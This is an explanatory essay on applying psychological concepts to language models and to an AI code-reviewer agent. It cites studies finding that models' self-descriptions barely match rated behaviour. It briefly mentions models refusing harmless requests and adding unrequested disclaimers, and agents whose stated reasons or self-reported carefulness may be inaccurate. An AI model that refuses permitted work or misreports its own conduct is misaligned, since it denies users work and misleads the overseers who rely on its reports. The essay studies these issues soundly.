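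A model that ignores the questions on a personality test can still get average scores like a typical person's. These tests reverse the scoring of some questions, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extroversion. If a model answers 4 to every question and half of them are reversed, it scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues note that in one large human sample, the averages for the five main personality traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66.

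The fault might lie with the human questionnaires, which ask about parties and moods. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. Their answers were very consistent and fell into five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

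Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched the ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18), where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but its interval also included zero. For guardedness, which people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above the average.

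With 25 models and noisy ratings, even a perfectly accurate questionnaire could have reached a correlation of only about 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. But the raters evidently saw real differences, because their ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of language models. Replies to single requests may also differ from how an agent behaves over a long job. Still, this is good evidence that a firm should not ask its reviewer agent how careful it is, even if the agent answers consistently, because consistent answers can be wrong.

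Having another model confirm a model's self-description may not help. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras regards it as suggestive.

Behavioural tests avoid the problem of self-description but can fail in other ways. Lin describes a puzzle about what a character in a story believes, which GPT-4 solved 97.5% of the time. When the experimenters changed the story so that the object was placed on a box instead of in it, the success rate fell to zero. GPT-4 is an old model, but rewording a test before believing its result is still a sensible precaution.

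A comparison between AI systems can survive changes of wording even when their individual scores do not. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models pairs of defensible choices that reflect different cultural values. Changing the framing could move a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, yet the models stayed in much the same order. Similarly, a firm may have good evidence that one reviewer agent is stricter than another but no good evidence that either is strict.

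### Invariance among people, and a middle course

If tests had to be perfectly invariant, psychologists would have to give up many comparisons between people. For *Are Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality Profiles Meaningful?* (2011), Timothy Church and colleagues gave a standard questionnaire to students in the United States, the Philippines and Mexico. About 40% to 50% of the questions worked differently across countries, but few psychologists would conclude that the concept of personality does not apply to Filipinos.

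This is a fair objection to treating any failure of invariance as fatal. But students in Manila and Chicago have the same kind of brain and grow up among other people, which is independent reason to think they share the trait. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) cites a related point by the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit, that researchers who extend a human consciousness test to animals can rely on similarities of body and evolution, which machines lack. Researchers can also drop a few badly translated questions and keep the rest, but that doesn't help when a respondent agrees with opposite statements. In either case, a failure is a stronger reason to doubt the score than to doubt the concept, because it could mean that the test is bad or that the trait is different.

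Sühr and colleagues propose that researchers stop giving human tests to AI systems and develop new tests for these systems instead. Lin proposes a middle course, the "computational analog", which is a version of a psychological concept that keeps its role in a theory but allows for a different mechanism. To make one, a researcher removes whatever applies only to people, ties the rest to observable output, chooses a cautious name and tests the result. If it fails, she changes the name or the concept. How much evidence she needs depends on her claim. If she uses a model to sort customer complaints, she needs to show only that it sorts them accurately, but if she claims that it has a trait, she needs evidence about the trait.

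Carefulness could have an analog for an AI agent that reviews code. Among people, it helps explain why some reviewers find more faults of every kind, even when nobody is watching. Human carefulness also includes worry about mistakes, which an engineer adapting the concept would drop because there is no good evidence that the agent worries. She could keep "thoroughness" and measure it by how many of the affected files the agent opens, how many tests it runs and how many planted faults it finds. Thoroughness is a useful concept if these measures rise and fall together across different jobs; otherwise, she should report them separately.

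She also needs to know how often her test gives the wrong answer. Van Rooyen measured this for a test from consciousness research, where "consciousness" meant only that information becomes available for report and use. The test is used to decide whether responses to a faint stimulus vary smoothly or fall into two distinct states, and Van Rooyen ran it on simulated data for which the answer was known. With the statistical models from the human test unchanged, it wrongly indicated two states in 989 of 12,000 datasets that varied smoothly. In one setting, it did so 651 times in 1,000.

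The mistakes arose because the human test assumes that responses to every item start to rise at the same strength of stimulus, which had been harmless in the original setting. In the version for language models, the items are concepts that the model must recognise from clues, and some need more clues than others. At any strength, some items have passed their threshold and others have not, which looks like two states. A revised test made none of these mistakes and detected 599 of 600 datasets that really had two states, although its uncertainty intervals were often too narrow. Van Rooyen leaves open whether the test measures consciousness in a language model, since simulations with a known answer cannot settle that.

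The same exercise is worth doing for a review test, with sound changes mixed with the faulty ones, because an agent that rejected everything would find every fault. Small tests are also unreliable. If one agent finds 80% of faults and another finds 60%, the worse agent will do at least as well as the better one about 22% of the time on a test of ten equally difficult faults.

No score of this kind can show that the reviewer agent is accountable. A measure of accountability would have to track, for example, how often the directors ask about a faulty release and whether anything changes afterwards.

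### The intervention check

An intervention compares two versions of a system that differ only in a feature that should matter if the concept fits. Researchers need to predict beforehand how the versions' behaviour will differ. The concept loses support if both versions behave the same way, or if changing a feature that should be irrelevant has just as much effect.

Xian and colleagues propose a related criterion for organisational principles. They call a principle constructive if it raises expected performance above a baseline:

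E[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)].

*S* is the system, *H* is the new principle, *H*₀ is the baseline principle and *R* is the measure of performance. The average is over a set of tasks. If a coding agent succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks alone and on 80 with a reviewer, adding the reviewer is constructive for those tasks.

The system in *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* seems to meet this criterion. On 25 simulated wildfire tasks, its hierarchical teams achieved better final scores than language-model agents coordinated in four other ways. It was also among the three systems that made the fewest calls to the models, so extra computing is unlikely to explain the whole gain. An engineer would have good reason to choose this system for such tasks.

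Better performance alone does not show that the concept behind the design fits. In the coding example, as in Waites's writing system, the improvement might come from the additional attempt rather than from having a separate reviewer. If the original agent also succeeds on 80 tasks by revising its own work with the same computing budget, the reviewer was constructive by Xian and colleagues' criterion, but making it separate added nothing. A concept can also fit without improving performance, since a group that decides slowly and badly can still be a committee.

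In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing accountability itself. They gave each agent in a team a label from a RACI chart. They then moved the "accountable" label from the agent that chaired the team to the one that criticised its work, or removed the label, while keeping the models, roles and coordination method the same.

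When the agents voted or debated, the label made almost no difference. On school mathematics problems, the share of correct answers ranged from 0.57 to 0.60 with voting and from 0.73 to 0.77 with debate. The label did make a difference with a method in which the software has the accountable agent write the final answer. On questions that require combining facts from several texts, moving the label from chair to critic raised the score from 0.34 to 0.42 in one set of runs and from 0.34 to 0.48 in another. The chair and the critic used different models, so moving the label changed which model wrote the answer. The better position for the label could be different with other models.

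Chen and colleagues used only ten questions per condition and repeated each run three times, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. The explanation is more certain because it follows from how the software works. In this experiment, "accountable" meant "writes the final answer". *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) advises designers to build specialisation into the procedure and treat role labels as secondary, which fits this result.

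The results for voting and debate are weaker evidence than they look. The software ignored the label under those methods, so Chen and colleagues treat the three versions as identical and use them to estimate random variation. These comparisons therefore did not test whether an agent works differently when told that it will have to explain itself.

Research on people suggests how to test that. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed many experiments and found that people tend to think more carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. Those who learn this afterwards tend to defend what they have already decided. The engineer could give the reviewer agent the same set of changes under four conditions.

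| What the agent reads | What it will do if it behaves as people do |
|---|---|
| No mention of an auditor | Sets the baseline |
| Before the change, a notice that it must justify its verdict to an auditor | Finds more faults |
| The same notice after it has given a verdict, with a chance to revise | Mostly defends the verdict |
| Before the change, an equally long request to check carefully | Improves less than with the notice about the auditor |

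If asking the agent to check carefully works as well as telling it about the auditor, then accountability adds nothing to the prediction, because we only need to know that the agent checks more when asked. If the agent follows the whole human pattern, the concept has some predictive use for this model. Even then, the cause might be imitation of human writing, and the agent would have no obligation to explain itself to an auditor.

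### A plainer description of the reviewer agent

After the four checks, the engineer can keep whichever parts of the sentence passed and rewrite the rest. The figures in the table are invented.

| What the original sentence implied | What the checks showed | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| The agent controls what customers receive | True if the software enforces its verdicts | "The release tool accepts a change only after the agent approves it" |
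| The agent ensures quality | "Quality" had no definition, and the test covers only some faults | "In September, the agent found 83 of 100 planted faults and rejected 9 of 100 sound changes" |
| The agent explains its decisions | It gives reasons but owes nobody an explanation, and its reasons may be inaccurate | "The agent records a reason for each verdict, and staff check a sample against the code" |
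| The agent answers for mistakes | People and the firm do this | "The head of engineering explains faulty releases to the directors, and the firm compensates customers" |

The new description is much longer, which is a drawback in a document people have to read. It can keep "reviewer" as a short name for the agent, because the agent reads changes and approves or rejects them. "Accountable" now applies to the head of engineering, provided that the directors question her and can act on what they hear.

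Writing the plainer version may also reveal a gap. If nobody can agree on whose name belongs in the last row, no one at the firm answers for faulty releases, and no one did under the old sentence either. To fix that, the directors have to give someone the job and enough time and authority to do it, not just change the wording.

The firm will need to repeat some checks when it changes the system. A new model could alter the number of faults the agent finds and the way it responds to a notice about an auditor, so the firm would have to rerun both tests. The definition check needs less attention, since replacing the model does not give the agent a forum or anything to lose. The firm would need to repeat that check if it changed who can overrule the agent, or if a new law changed who must explain the agent's decisions.
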